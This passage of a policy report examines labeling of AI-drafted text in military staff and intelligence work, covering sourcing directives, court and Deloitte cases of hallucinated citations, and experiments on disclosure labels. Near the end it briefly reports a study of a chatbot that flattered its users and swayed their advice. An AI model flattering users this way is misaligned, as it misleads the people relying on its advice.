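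The design suits a product that no person wrote or edited. Software runs a fixed series of steps, so it can record which ones a machine performed. Nobody edits the result afterward, so the label stays accurate. Whitworth's phrase for such a product, "100 percent machine-generated", is also either correct or incorrect, so the label doesn't need to express degrees of machine involvement.

A staff officer may paste a model's paragraph into a word processor, cut a sentence, change "may" to "will" and add a figure from a patrol report. The software that wrote the paragraph has no record of those edits. A label marking the text as untouched by humans is now false, but removing it would hide the text's origin. Labeling the page as 60 percent model-written wouldn't help much either, because readers still couldn't tell whether the model wrote the claim that matters.

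A staff could adapt the label to show whether a person or the model did each task behind the main claim, instead of describing the whole page. For the brigade estimate, it might read: "Officer chose the reports. Model drew the conclusion. Sergeant checked the convoy sighting only." A person has to write even this short label, and busy people will often skip it.

Mixed products may also be the most important. Whitworth said that in targeting, warning and navigation safety, a human may need to double-check the model's output. If that person corrects anything, the product is no longer wholly machine-made, and a commander needs to know what the person changed.

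### Where the duty to cite ends

The exercise agency's assessment started with endnotes and a notice. The duty to keep them depends on who handles the text next.

The sourcing duty still applies if the agency makes its own slide from the assessment. ODNI requires sourcing information in every distributed version of a covered product, with limited exceptions, and ICD 203 applies its analytic standards to charts and other visual material. Even if the agency removes the most secret content from a copy, that copy should keep some sourcing.

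The division's intelligence section then uses the assessment to write its annex. ICD 206 applies to agencies and offices in the intelligence community, including the intelligence elements of the armed services, so military analysts can fall under it. But it covers a product only if the product is on the official list and an agency's analytic component created it for readers outside the agency. An annex that a division staff writes for its own commander's order won't normally meet those conditions, so the section chief can cite the assessment as "(report 12)", or not cite it at all, without violating the directive.

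The operations section finally reduces the annex to a bullet, "14th Bde ready to attack in 72 hrs." The operations section isn't an intelligence organization, so ICD 206 doesn't apply to it. If its officers used a model, the Army's labeling guidance applies, but that guidance doesn't call for the assessment's endnotes. The agency would have to source the same words if it put them on the same kind of slide.

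Joint or service doctrine, or a headquarters' own standing procedures, could apply ICD 203 and ICD 206 to a command staff. The duty would then come from that doctrine or those procedures, so an officer should check both before treating endnotes as optional.

If an agency can't include full sourcing at first, for example because of a crisis or "unit-level military operations", it must reissue the product with its sources as soon as feasible and within 30 days. For an attack expected in 72 hours, the endnotes could arrive 27 days too late to help the commander decide. They would still be useful to other analysts who may build on the product, but nobody has to correct the slides.

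Intelligence products for public release are an exception, because agencies remove the sourcing information before publication. The 2002 white paper on Iraq would therefore still have had no endnotes under ICD 206. The public affairs rules require the military to disclose central AI content to the public, while the intelligence rules withhold the sources. Secrecy is a good reason to withhold them, but neither set of rules gives an outside reader both the AI disclosure and the sources.

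Extending all of ICD 206 to staff papers would be a mistake. An annex with 40 sourced claims would need up to 360 entries, and staffs working through the night would fill them in badly or not at all. ODNI's treatment of downgraded products suggests a method that takes much less work. If the analyst used an official identifier, it can remain as the only part of the endnote, because it is unclassified and still lets an authorized reader find the source. A staff could similarly put a report number next to each important claim and keep it there in every version, including the slide. "14th Bde could attack in 72 hrs if refueled (rpt 12)" is about the same length as the bullet the commander saw. For a model's own estimate, the number could refer to the saved prompt and answer.

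### Changes since 2025

The policy basis for ICD 505 is weaker now than when ODNI signed it. According to its text, the directive advances the goals of NSM-25, which President Trump rescinded in June 2026. Its risk rules also come from that memorandum and the accompanying framework. An official could argue that the "associated guidance" Trump rescinded with the memorandum includes ICD 505.

The notice rule is probably still in force, because ODNI issued the directive under the National Security Act and other standing authorities, and the rule itself doesn't refer to NSM-25. ODNI also amended the directive after Trump's January 2025 orders on diversity programs and kept the rule. But agencies are under pressure to adopt AI faster. The June memorandum directs ODNI and the FBI to build "deep, proactive" relationships with leading AI companies, according to *Trump memo pushes national-security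 agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

No revision from 2026 appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*, an unofficial list that includes ICD 203, ICD 206, ICD 505 and the 2024 standard. This is weak evidence that none was issued, because the newest date on the list is March 2025 and the list omits a 2022 amendment to ICD 203.

The intelligence community may issue more guidance on open sources. Jason Barrett, its senior official for open-source intelligence, called the 2024 standard "the first of several updates" in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*. A rule for citing models that summarize classified reports is more urgent, because the military is now moving those models onto its classified networks.

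## Whether an officer's review and signature can replace a label

A division staff may have no duty to cite a language model, but someone on it usually signs the paper. Many officers would say the signature is enough. In their view, a lieutenant colonel who signs an annex is responsible for it, and no one else needs to know whether the first draft came from a captain, last year's file or a chatbot.

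### The case for relying on the signature

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. By signing, a named officer adopts the text.
2. The officer has checked it first.
3. The officer answers for any errors in it.
4. A commander needs to know only that a competent person has checked the text and will answer for it.
5. Therefore the signature gives the commander everything a label would.

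An officer's review and signature have strong advantages over a label. A signature means the same thing whoever wrote the draft, so nobody has to decide whether a draft counts as AI output "in part" because AI corrected a comma. A label can also give the officer an excuse to feel less responsible for the part the machine wrote. An officer whose reputation depends on an annex has a reason to check it, while anyone can add a label without checking anything.

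Military guidance partly supports the argument. The U.S. Army makes users responsible for products and decisions, and gives them "sole responsibility" for accepting a tool's output. They are "not inherently responsible" for the output itself, so their responsibility begins when they accept it. The U.S. Marine Corps left out that exemption and made Marines responsible "once they have accepted the output". Its *Practical AI Use for Marines* repeats the accountability rule for GenAI.mil, with "user" and "accountable" in capital letters.

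The Army and the Marine Corps both put their labeling rule directly after their rule on responsibility. If responsibility made labels unnecessary, the labeling rule would have no purpose. The Marine guide also lists "annotation" alongside verification when it tells Marines to manage the risks of AI.

These clauses also apply to whoever operated the tool. On a staff, that is usually the action officer, but the ownership argument relies on the signer. Under ordinary military practice, the signer is presumably answerable too, but the AI guidance doesn't mention signers.

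### Signing what someone else drafted

In *Disclosing and Citing Generative Artificial Intelligence in Air Force Writing* (2024), Maj. Jeremy DeLaCerda, an Air Force lawyer, points out that an action officer typically researches and drafts a military document and someone else signs it. The signer may therefore adopt a text without knowing that a model wrote it. Some products, including the slide in the 14th Brigade example, have no signature.

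This happened to two American federal judges in 2025. On July 20, Judge Henry Wingate's court in Mississippi issued an order in his name that paused a state law against diversity programs in public schools. A law clerk, a junior lawyer who assists the judge, had drafted it with Perplexity, an AI search tool. In a letter to the federal courts' administrative office, Wingate (2025) explained that drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, but that someone had posted an early draft that had skipped them. The defendants found errors in the order and filed a motion to correct it, and the court replaced it three days after issuing it.

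In the other case, a law school intern for Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey used ChatGPT. FedScoop quotes Neals as saying the intern acted "without authorization, without disclosure". Both orders contained misquotations and named parties that weren't in the case. According to the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*, both judges withdrew them after litigants pointed out the errors.

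The litigants could see that the text was wrong but could not tell what had caused the errors. In an order on August 1, Wingate called the mistakes "clerical". He confirmed the use of AI only in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to ask about it.

Grassley takes the ownership view. In a statement from the Senate Judiciary Committee, he argued that it "ultimately doesn't matter" which junior person made the errors, since a lawyer can't excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal. He is right about blame, but he also called on both judges to put their original orders back on the public record so that people could see what had changed. Someone who holds the judge fully responsible can still want a record that the judge's name on the order doesn't provide.

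### What a reviewer checks

The second premise is that the officer has checked the text, but a signature doesn't show what the officer checked. For example, the consulting firm Deloitte wrote a 237-page report on welfare compliance for the Australian government in July 2025. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) describes the report's references to academic papers that don't exist and its invented quotation from a court judgment.

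Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, discovered the errors. He noticed that the report credited a colleague, a professor of constitutional law, with a book he had never heard of on a subject outside her field. He said he knew at once that it was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret". Rudge alerted the press, and on August 22 a newspaper asked Deloitte about four suspicious references.

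The errors came from work most people would consider harmless. The finance department had agreed to let Deloitte use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyze computer code. But Deloitte (2025) told the department in a letter on September 2 that its team had also used AI at the very end, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. The team gave the tools a full list of sources and a style guide, but some of the citations still came back wrong. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, both long out of date, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes.

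Deloitte wrote that its staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later its chief executive apologized to the employment department, and Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both accounts can be true if someone looked over the output but the firm's wider review didn't happen. A reader of the July report had no way to know any of this, because it carried the firm's name and didn't mention AI. The revised version disclosed the use of AI. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published another corrected version in February 2026, as its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) shows.

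A reviewer who doesn't know that a model drafted a text may also look for the wrong errors. This is an inference, not an experimental finding. A captain who cites a patrol report has usually had it open, so the reviewer checks whether it supports the claim and is still current, but wouldn't normally think to check whether it exists.

Suppose an annex has 40 references, four of them invented, and the reviewer has time to read ten sources chosen at random. The reviewer has about a 30 percent chance of missing all four invented ones. A reviewer who knew that a model had handled the references could first check whether each of the 40 exists, which might take an hour and would find all four. But the team at Deloitte knew it had used AI and still missed errors, so telling a reviewer about the model doesn't guarantee a good check.

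A defender of the ownership argument could reply that the remedy is better review. Wingate now has a second law clerk independently review every draft before he sees it, and his staff attach a printout of every cited case. These checks would catch an invented case whether a model or a clerk had made it up. Neals instead issued a written ban on using AI to draft opinions, along with a review policy, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

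Wingate's remedy is the best version of the ownership argument, and a staff able to work this way would lose little by leaving labels off. But the remedy works mostly because of the attached cases, which let the judge see the evidence for each citation before signing, so he no longer has to trust that someone checked it.

### Blame comes too late for the decision

Responsibility for a decision makes people more careful before they make it, because they expect to take the blame. This works less well when the signer doesn't know there is anything unusual to be careful about.

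Responsibility mostly determines who is penalized after a mistake. Deloitte agreed to refund its last installment, but the newspaper's questions came seven weeks after the date of the report. The commander in the brigade example has 72 hours. If an error in the annex leads the commander to move the reserve to the wrong place, disciplining the section chief won't bring it back in time.

Before the decision, the commander may have time for only three or four questions. The signature helps by showing whom to ask, but it doesn't show what to ask about. A note beside the 72-hour figure reading "model's estimate, tank condition unchecked" would show the commander where to start. The fourth premise is the weakest because a commander also needs to know which claims have the least support, and an officer can take full responsibility for an annex without identifying them.

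A bare "AI used" label at the bottom of the page wouldn't reveal it either. A commander who had to choose between that label and a review by an officer who had compared every claim with its source should choose the review. But a staff can provide both, because a line about what the model did takes only seconds to add.

### DeLaCerda's proposal to put the check in writing

DeLaCerda proposed in December 2024 that the Air Force combine labels with human review. Any document created with the help of generative AI would have a prominent disclosure saying so and a certification that a person had checked the AI-generated material. Each generated passage would also have a citation explaining which tool the writer used and what it produced. The Air Force doesn't seem to have adopted the proposal.

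The model wording certifies that all AI-generated text "has been verified as accurate by a human", unless otherwise noted. The exception is for writers who quote an AI error to expose it. DeLaCerda chose "by a human" over "by the author" so that the signer, the action officer, or another staff member could do the checking.

That flexibility suits a staff, but it gives up the main advantage of a signature, which is that the commander knows whom to ask. The statement also omits what the human compared the text with. Some of the court rules DeLaCerda drew on are more specific. One federal judge in Texas requires a person to check any AI-drafted language against printed law reports or traditional legal databases. The invented note in the brigade estimate, "Sgt. Ortiz checked the convoy sighting against report 12," is also shorter and more useful than the model certification.

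DeLaCerda wants writers to leave out generated material they can't verify with an outside source. This is a good rule for a tank's range or a court case, but nobody can verify a forecast like the 14th Brigade's 65 percent until the 72 hours are over. Before then, an officer could honestly certify only that the estimate follows from the two reports.

The proposal exempts tools that support a document without producing it, such as search engines and grammar checkers. A tool passes DeLaCerda's test if it leads the writer to a separate source that can be verified, or prompts the writer to make an independent decision. This would keep labels off papers where a grammar checker fixed two commas. However, many writers would also count footnote formatting as support, and the errors in Deloitte's references arose at that step.

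DeLaCerda also doesn't discuss what happens when someone shortens a certified document. The certification on the brigade annex could be true and still not cover "now refueled", which the planning officer wrote afterward, so each new version would need its own check.

### Why not say nothing, or say it on everything?

One of the two alternatives DeLaCerda considers is to allow AI without disclosure. He rejects it because false information could get into Air Force documents and readers couldn't trace its source. It would also waste time, because AI text is hard to recognize and every reader would have to inspect every document for it. He argues that a unit can't function that way. The writer usually knows whether a model helped and can say so in one line, while ten readers might each spend half an hour trying to work it out.

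The other alternative is to require every document to state whether its writer used generative AI. DeLaCerda grants that this would protect readers equally well but thinks it is more than is necessary. The Air Force forbids plagiarism, but it doesn't make authors certify on every memo that they haven't plagiarized. It expects them to be honest, and he would trust them in the same way about their use of AI.

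In a footnote, he says that a statement on every document would become more appropriate if people generally came to use generative AI without attribution. In 2024 he thought society was moving toward disclosure.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose 60 percent of a headquarters' papers contain some model-written text. If drafters disclose it nine times out of ten, about 13 percent of the papers without a notice contain AI text, and a reader can mostly trust the absence of a notice. If they disclose it half the time, the figure rises to about 43 percent, and the missing notice means very little. A required yes-or-no line would help in the second case, because a forgetful officer would leave a visible blank. (A careless one could still write "no" out of habit.)

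There don't seem to be public figures on how often staffs disclose AI use, so it's hard to say whether DeLaCerda's condition has been met. It is probably closer to being met than it was in 2024. The Pentagon has since told everyone to use AI daily, and the Marine Corps' latest message on the subject doesn't mention labels. The comparison with plagiarism has also become weaker. Officers know that copying is wrong, so readers can assume a memo wasn't copied unless it says otherwise. They can't tell from a missing label whether an officer used a model, because superiors now want officers to use them.

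### Reports to Congress

Pentagon leaders have described drafting official reports with AI as a success. In April 2026 Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, talked about a short-staffed team that owed Congress a report. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), he told the team to "use GenAI.mil, do the best you can". About a week later they told him it was the best report they had written in five years. Glassman didn't name the report, so outsiders can't check its references as Rudge did with Deloitte's.

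In June, Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, gave a similar example at an event whose transcript appears in Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026). He described loading "all the papers" into the tool and having it draft an annual report in five hours instead of 200. Such savings are appealing to a department whose required reports to Congress rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to government figures cited in Rogelberg's *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (2026). Rogelberg also points out that the quality of the AI-assisted work remains unproven.

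Michael didn't say whether the five hours include checking. If a report relies on 80 documents and a reviewer spends 15 minutes comparing the text with each, checking takes 20 hours. The department would still save 175 of the original 200 hours, so it has time for a thorough check. Neither official said whether Congress learns that a model drafted the text.

When asked about models that make things up, Michael replied that "there's risks in everything" and pointed to written policies, guardrails and an hour-long training session that 50,000 people had taken, about 3 percent of the 1.5 million users he claimed. He was talking about ordinary employees, whom he distinguished from forces in the field. But he later described AI reducing the drudgery of mundane tasks in a conflict, including generating an order "to present to the chain of command." A commander approving an order needs the same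 information about it as about an annex.

### Who would find the error in an annex

None of these cases of unmarked errors comes from inside a military command. The closest military example is the faulty AI-generated test question at Fort Leavenworth, which the test writer caught. The public cases also can't show how common such errors are, because they include only errors that somebody noticed and reported.

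In these cases, outsiders noticed the errors. Rudge was an outside expert who knew the professor's work, and the litigants had lawyers with every reason to read the judges' orders closely. An annex for a division commander has few readers like that. Outside experts can't see it if it's classified, and an enemy who spotted a mistake in it would be unlikely to point it out. Staffs may be making fewer errors than Deloitte, or they may be making just as many with nobody outside to find them.

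Better reporting inside the Defense Department could help settle this. The House Armed Services Committee has described a provision in a draft of the 2027 defense bill that would set up a department program to report, track and analyze AI incidents. The program would apply only to "covered" incidents, and a wrong figure in an annex might not count as one.

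## What disclosure does to readers and to the people asked to disclose

An incident program would count errors only after somebody had found them, whereas a label is meant to make the reader check a paragraph more closely before acting on it. That works only if the drafter is willing to attach the label and the reader notices it and responds sensibly. Researchers have tested each of these steps experimentally, mostly since 2024. None of the experiments described here lists military officers or intelligence analysts among its participants, so applying the results to a headquarters takes some guesswork.

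### Do readers notice the label?

Some people miss a label even when researchers tell them to read it. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, gave 40 people at a research institute short news articles that ChatGPT had edited or largely written. Each label was either one line or a full paragraph at the top of the article, and the researchers told everyone to read it first. Six people later said that in at least one session they hadn't noticed or read the label.

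People also forget where material came from. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either an agency photograph or a similar AI image, and gave some of them a photo credit or an AI label. Afterward, participants remembered the picture's origin poorly, and many thought the real photograph was AI-generated. A commander who sees a slide for a minute during a long briefing may not remember its origin much better.

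### Does the label change what they believe?

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a message written by GPT-4o in favor of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model wrote the message, told another that a human policy expert did, and told a third nothing about authorship. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

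The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6 percent believed it, so most had noticed it. The label made no significant difference to their support, to how accurate they thought the message was or to whether they would share it. The estimated difference in support between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Even the largest difference in that interval is about a fifth of the messages' average effect.

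In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) gave 3,861 British adults, recruited through random sampling of addresses, an article about universal basic income laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with a line naming ChatGPT as its author. These readers rated the article 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale, about 4 percent of the scale's range. They were also less interested in the policy, but their support for it didn't differ significantly from that of the other readers.

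The two studies' results on accuracy may differ because Gallegos and colleagues called the model an expert, while Wang and colleagues just named ChatGPT. Both found that readers reach much the same conclusion with or without the label. A commander who reacted this way would think slightly less of the labelled paragraph but still move the reserve. Both teams collected their data in mid-2024, when about half of the British participants had heard little or nothing about generative AI, so readers today may respond differently.

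### Does it make their judgment more accurate?

Labeling text as AI-generated can make readers more suspicious of it without helping them find the errors. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested such labels on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label lowered the perceived accuracy of both true and false headlines, whether a person or a machine had written them. Participants didn't take "AI-generated" to mean false, but they did assume that the headline was written entirely by AI.

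Labels work better on pictures. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts and asked whether the events in them had happened. Labels reduced belief in the AI images by about 0.27 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. However, knowing that a photograph of an event is machine-made is a good reason to doubt that the event happened as shown. A machine-written paragraph can easily be true, so readers learn much less about its accuracy from knowing its origin.

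The most encouraging result is that readers checked sources more often when articles were labeled. Prajod and colleagues let participants use a token to see an article's source, after telling them that tokens were limited. Participants checked the source for about 31 percent of the unlabeled articles, 42 percent of those with a one-line label and 46 percent of those with a detailed one. Only some of these differences were statistically significant. The label may also explain only part of the increase, because the unlabeled articles always came first and several participants admitted using a token only because they had reached the last article. Still, a commander who asks to see the source is much more likely to find an invented figure than one who only feels a little less confident in it.

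### Readers who see no label

Most staff text will reach the commander without a label, and people tend to treat such text as human-written. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) gave each of 647 Americans one of four emails, such as a job application or feedback from a colleague. They told some participants that the sender had written it alone, some that AI had generated it, and some that it could be either. They told the rest nothing about its origin. Participants who knew AI had generated the email had a much worse impression of the sender. Those told nothing rated the sender about as highly as those who knew a person had written it.

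*People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports that heavy users of AI were no more suspicious of other people's messages than anyone else. Almost half of the participants had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks, so they knew what it could do. A second experiment with 654 people gave the same result. An officer who drafts with GenAI.mil every day may still assume that a person wrote the annex from the next office.

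Gallegos and colleagues found more doubt. In their unlabeled group, 39 percent thought a human had written the message, 31 percent thought AI had, and the rest weren't sure. But the researchers had asked them directly, which itself makes people consider that AI might be the author, and nobody normally asks a commander to guess who drafted a slide.

Labeling some items can make people more likely to assume the others are genuine. In the Instagram experiment, people who saw labels on some pictures became slightly more likely to believe the unlabeled ones, including AI images that the researchers had deliberately left unlabeled. The effect was about a fifth as large as the label's direct effect.

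Expertise doesn't solve the problem either. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 readers with a background in machine learning to judge research abstracts written by people, written by a model, or written by people and edited by a model. The readers couldn't reliably tell them apart, even though the model was small, but they were confident in their guesses and let those guesses affect their ratings. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found no penalty for unlabeled posts that AI had altered. It also warns that a post can seem more credible when a model adds new material, although nobody has verified anything. A thin paragraph in an annex could gain credibility in the same way.

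### What disclosure costs the writer

A label has a small effect on what people believe about a text and a clearer effect on what they think of its author. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments, and in each one people trusted those who disclosed using AI less than those who didn't. More than 5,000 people took part, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors, according to the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025). According to the university's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students' trust in a professor fell by 16 percent when they learned that the professor graded with AI, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20 percent.

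The trust penalty for disclosing AI use remained when Schilke and Reimann varied the wording of the disclosure, and it didn't depend on whether disclosure was voluntary. It was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. People lost even more trust in someone when a third party exposed the AI use. Similarly, in Long's study of health messages, the source lost more credibility when readers learned late about undisclosed AI use than when it was disclosed early. However, readers learned less from the message when AI use was disclosed early.

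In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to three impressions. Readers think a person who discloses AI use works in an unusual way, is less committed to the job, and is presenting something that isn't really their own judgment. The first impression should weaken as AI use becomes normal. The second is a bigger problem for a junior officer, because superiors often judge effort from written work.

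In spring 2026, the software company Atlassian ran an experiment that more closely resembles work on a military staff. It asked 961 American office workers to evaluate the same email summarizing a business proposal, with or without a note saying AI had helped. The note made them 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the email's author to a senior leader for a prominent project. When the author said AI had saved them time, 43 percent recommended them, compared with 51 percent when the author said they had used it to support the team and the client.

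This result is awkward for the Navy, which has promised to recognize the people who save the most time with AI. A sailor who reports those savings could earn praise from the program but lose some standing with the paper's reader.

### How many people conceal it

Survey results vary widely, partly because the questions differ. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Are your employees lying to you?* Shibu's (2025) *Employees Are Secretly Using This Hack to Do Less Work* reports that 57 percent of the employees surveyed had hidden their AI use and presented AI-generated work as their own.

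Among 2,037 working Americans, the share who admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7 percent in 2025 to 32.5 percent in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work* describes a July 2026 poll of 7,200 adults in which 46 percent said they wouldn't reveal AI help with work under their own name, while 54 percent thought others should. Atlassian's survey of 1,006 workers found that nearly 80 percent are open with their managers and peers about using AI.

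These figures can all be roughly right, because someone who is usually open about AI may have hidden it once, and telling a colleague in conversation is easier than writing it on a document. The last three surveys come from companies that sell AI or workplace software. A reasonable guess is that between a third and a half of employees have concealed AI use or would, but the surveys don't show how often employees conceal it, and none reports a separate figure for the military.

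### The penalty in a rank structure

On a staff, the person who reads a drafter's AI disclosure often also writes or contributes to the drafter's evaluation, which compares the officer with peers and helps decide promotions and assignments. Suppose two captains each draft a paragraph with a model and only one says so. If the paragraphs are equally good, their section chief may conclude that the captain who didn't disclose worked harder. This can happen even if the chief doesn't disapprove of AI or notice making the comparison.

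The section chief has the same incentive one level up. The annex goes to the chief of staff as the intelligence section's work, so a label on it could affect how the chief of staff rates the section chief. Each editor therefore has a small personal reason to drop the label, in addition to saving space.

A drafter who thought only about trust would disclose AI use if that lost less trust than exposure would, multiplied by the chance of exposure. If exposure would lose three times as much trust as disclosure, the drafter would disclose only if the chance of exposure was above one in three. For one paragraph in a long annex, the chance is probably far lower. This calculation leaves out the greatest harm, which falls on the commander who acts on a false figure.

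Military culture could instead encourage disclosure. Officers are supposed to be honest with their superiors, and many will label their work even if it hurts them. A chief would also find it hard to criticize a captain for following orders to use AI. In Atlassian's experiment, the impression of laziness almost disappeared among people whose workplaces celebrated AI use. That is only a correlation, since Atlassian didn't assign people to workplaces. A headquarters can also celebrate AI use without anyone labeling the documents. A commander who labeled their own AI-assisted memos would make labeling safer for everyone below them.

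A mandatory label would make the comparison between the captains fairer, because both would have to use it. The penalty Schilke and Reimann found would still apply, but it would no longer fall only on the officer who chose to disclose.

### What a missing label means

Suppose that 80 percent of a headquarters' documents are AI-assisted, that drafters label 30 percent of those, and that nobody labels a purely human document. Out of 100 documents, 24 have a label and 76 don't. Of those 76, 20 are purely human and 56, or about 74 percent, are AI-assisted.

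In general, if a is the share of documents that are AI-assisted and r is the share of those that drafters label, the chance that an unlabeled document is AI-assisted is a(1 − r) / (1 − ar). With a at 80 percent, it changes as follows:

| Share of AI-assisted documents with a label | Chance that an unlabeled document is AI-assisted |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 30% | 74% |
| 58% | 63% |
| 90% | 29% |
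| 97% | 11% |

The 58 percent is the labeling rate that *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) reports for a sample of AI content on four social media platforms, not for military documents. All four platforms apply some labels automatically, so a staff that relies on voluntary disclosure could easily have a lower rate.

If 30 percent of machine drafts are labeled, a missing label should lower the reader's estimate that a document was machine-drafted only from 80 to 74 percent. A reader who takes a missing label as a sign of human authorship will be wrong about three times in four, and the experiments suggest that many readers do take it that way. According to Zhu and Molnar, a consistent reader would instead average the trust they would give a human draft and a machine draft, weighted by the probability of each. If a commander would give a human draft 80 points out of 100 for trust and a machine draft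 50, an unlabeled document should get 0.26 × 80 + 0.74 × 50, or about 58, but a commander who never considers how it was drafted gives it 80.

The calculation assumes that labeled and unlabeled AI documents are otherwise alike. If the officers who label their work are also the ones who check it, unchecked text will be more common in the unlabeled documents. A commander would then have more reason to worry about those, even though they look like ordinary staff papers.

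### When nearly every document has a label

Better compliance solves that problem but makes the label less informative. Suppose drafters label 95 of 100 papers, and ten of the 100 contain a serious error. Even if all ten of those papers are labeled, seeing the label raises the chance that a paper contains a serious error only from 10 percent to 10.5 percent (10 in 95). The five unlabeled papers look safe, but the commander still doesn't know which of the other 95 to question.

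Readers would probably also stop looking at a notice that appears on everything. Some of the people Prajod and colleagues interviewed compared long AI labels to cookie notices, which they accept without reading. Label fatigue is plausible, but this evidence for it is thin because the participants spent about an hour with the labels, whereas a staff officer would see them every day for years. Wang and colleagues offer an indirect hint. They expected reading about generative AI first to strengthen people's reactions to a label, but it weakened the label's effect on perceived accuracy.

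### The case against labels, and what more detail could fix

One objection to labels is that readers will discount sound work. In the three experiments in *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2025), raters couldn't tell AI text from human text without labels. With labels, they strongly preferred text labeled as human-written, even when the researchers had swapped the labels. A commander with this bias might ignore a correct warning because a model drafted it.

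A discount would usually change a decision only in close cases. If a commander took 4 points off a probability, by loose analogy with the 4 percent that Wang and colleagues found, the brigade's 65 percent would become 61, and the reserve would still move. A well-supported 53 percent would become 49, and the reserve would stay where it was. Some discount is reasonable, because 66 percent of the employees surveyed for Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* said they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it. But a bare label leads readers to discount checked and unchecked text alike.

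A more informative label could separate the two. Suppose 20 of the 100 papers are marked "main figure not checked", and those 20 contain eight of the ten errors. If the commander has time to question 20 papers, choosing the marked ones would find eight errors, while choosing at random from the 95 labeled "AI used" would find about two. These numbers are invented, and the advantage disappears if drafters claim checks they didn't make.

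In research on online platforms, *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) similarly argues that yes-or-no labels give people too little information to act on. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) reports that a European Union code on marking AI content proposes a common icon with a second layer that explains what was manipulated. On a staff, the first layer could be a few words on the slide, and the second could be the drafter's full note in the running estimate.

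The experimental evidence on detailed labels is mixed. Of the 34 people whose results Prajod and colleagues analyzed, 22 preferred the detailed label, and 15 suggested a short label that readers could open for more detail. The team's eye-tracking paper, *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026), found that one-line labels made people look longer at the page and move their eyes around it more, while detailed labels didn't. The researchers think a brief label raises a question it doesn't answer.

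But detailed labels also reduced trust in lifestyle articles, and 28 percent of readers would subscribe to a news outlet that used them, compared with 50 percent when there was no label. This happened even though the labels included an assurance that a human had reviewed the article. The assurance was general, like the Pentagon's model notice for press releases, and didn't identify any claim that someone had checked.

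More specific wording may not be enough either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners above a chatbot that tended to flatter its users. A plain AI notice made no measurable difference. Warnings about the flattery slightly lowered users' trust in the chatbot but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them. A commander might likewise read "tanks unchecked" and still move the reserve. The note would work better if the headquarters required someone, before the decision, to check the claim or tell the commander why they can't.

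The stigma is harder to remove, but a staff could avoid much of it by marking whether each important claim has been checked, whoever wrote it. Labels such as "checked against report 12" and "not checked" apply equally well to a captain's guess and a model's, so a captain who used AI would not stand out. The fuller note could record the AI's role, so that a planning officer could still see that several sections had relied on the same model.

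A staff college could test whether these labels help officers catch errors. Instructors could plant one serious error in an exercise annex and give each officer one of three versions: no label, "AI used", or a line stating what nobody had checked. They would then count how many officers in each group found the error before deciding. If 20 percent found it with one version and 40 percent with another, about 80 officers per version would give the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

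## Marks and records that can outlast editing

A line such as "main figure not checked" helps a commander only if an officer types it and every later editor leaves it in. Software can avoid relying on a typed line by storing a note inside the file, hiding a statistical pattern in the wording, estimating from the finished text whether a machine wrote it, or saving the officer's request and the model's answer. How much these techniques help a commander depends on whether they still work after staff copy a paragraph into a new document, retype a shorter version on a slide, print it or read it aloud.

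### Notes stored inside the file

Metadata is information stored in a file about the file itself, such as its author, date and title. The Department of Defense instruction on public affairs requires staff to back up the visible notice by putting the same information in the description field of the file's metadata. It also requires the department's chief information officer to define metadata requirements for AI-generated content. These rules don't apply to an intelligence annex, so its description field can stay blank.

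Anyone who can edit a file can usually rewrite its description field, and a reader may see no sign of the change. Content credentials make it harder to do this unnoticed. They are signed metadata in a format designed by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies that includes Microsoft, Google and OpenAI.

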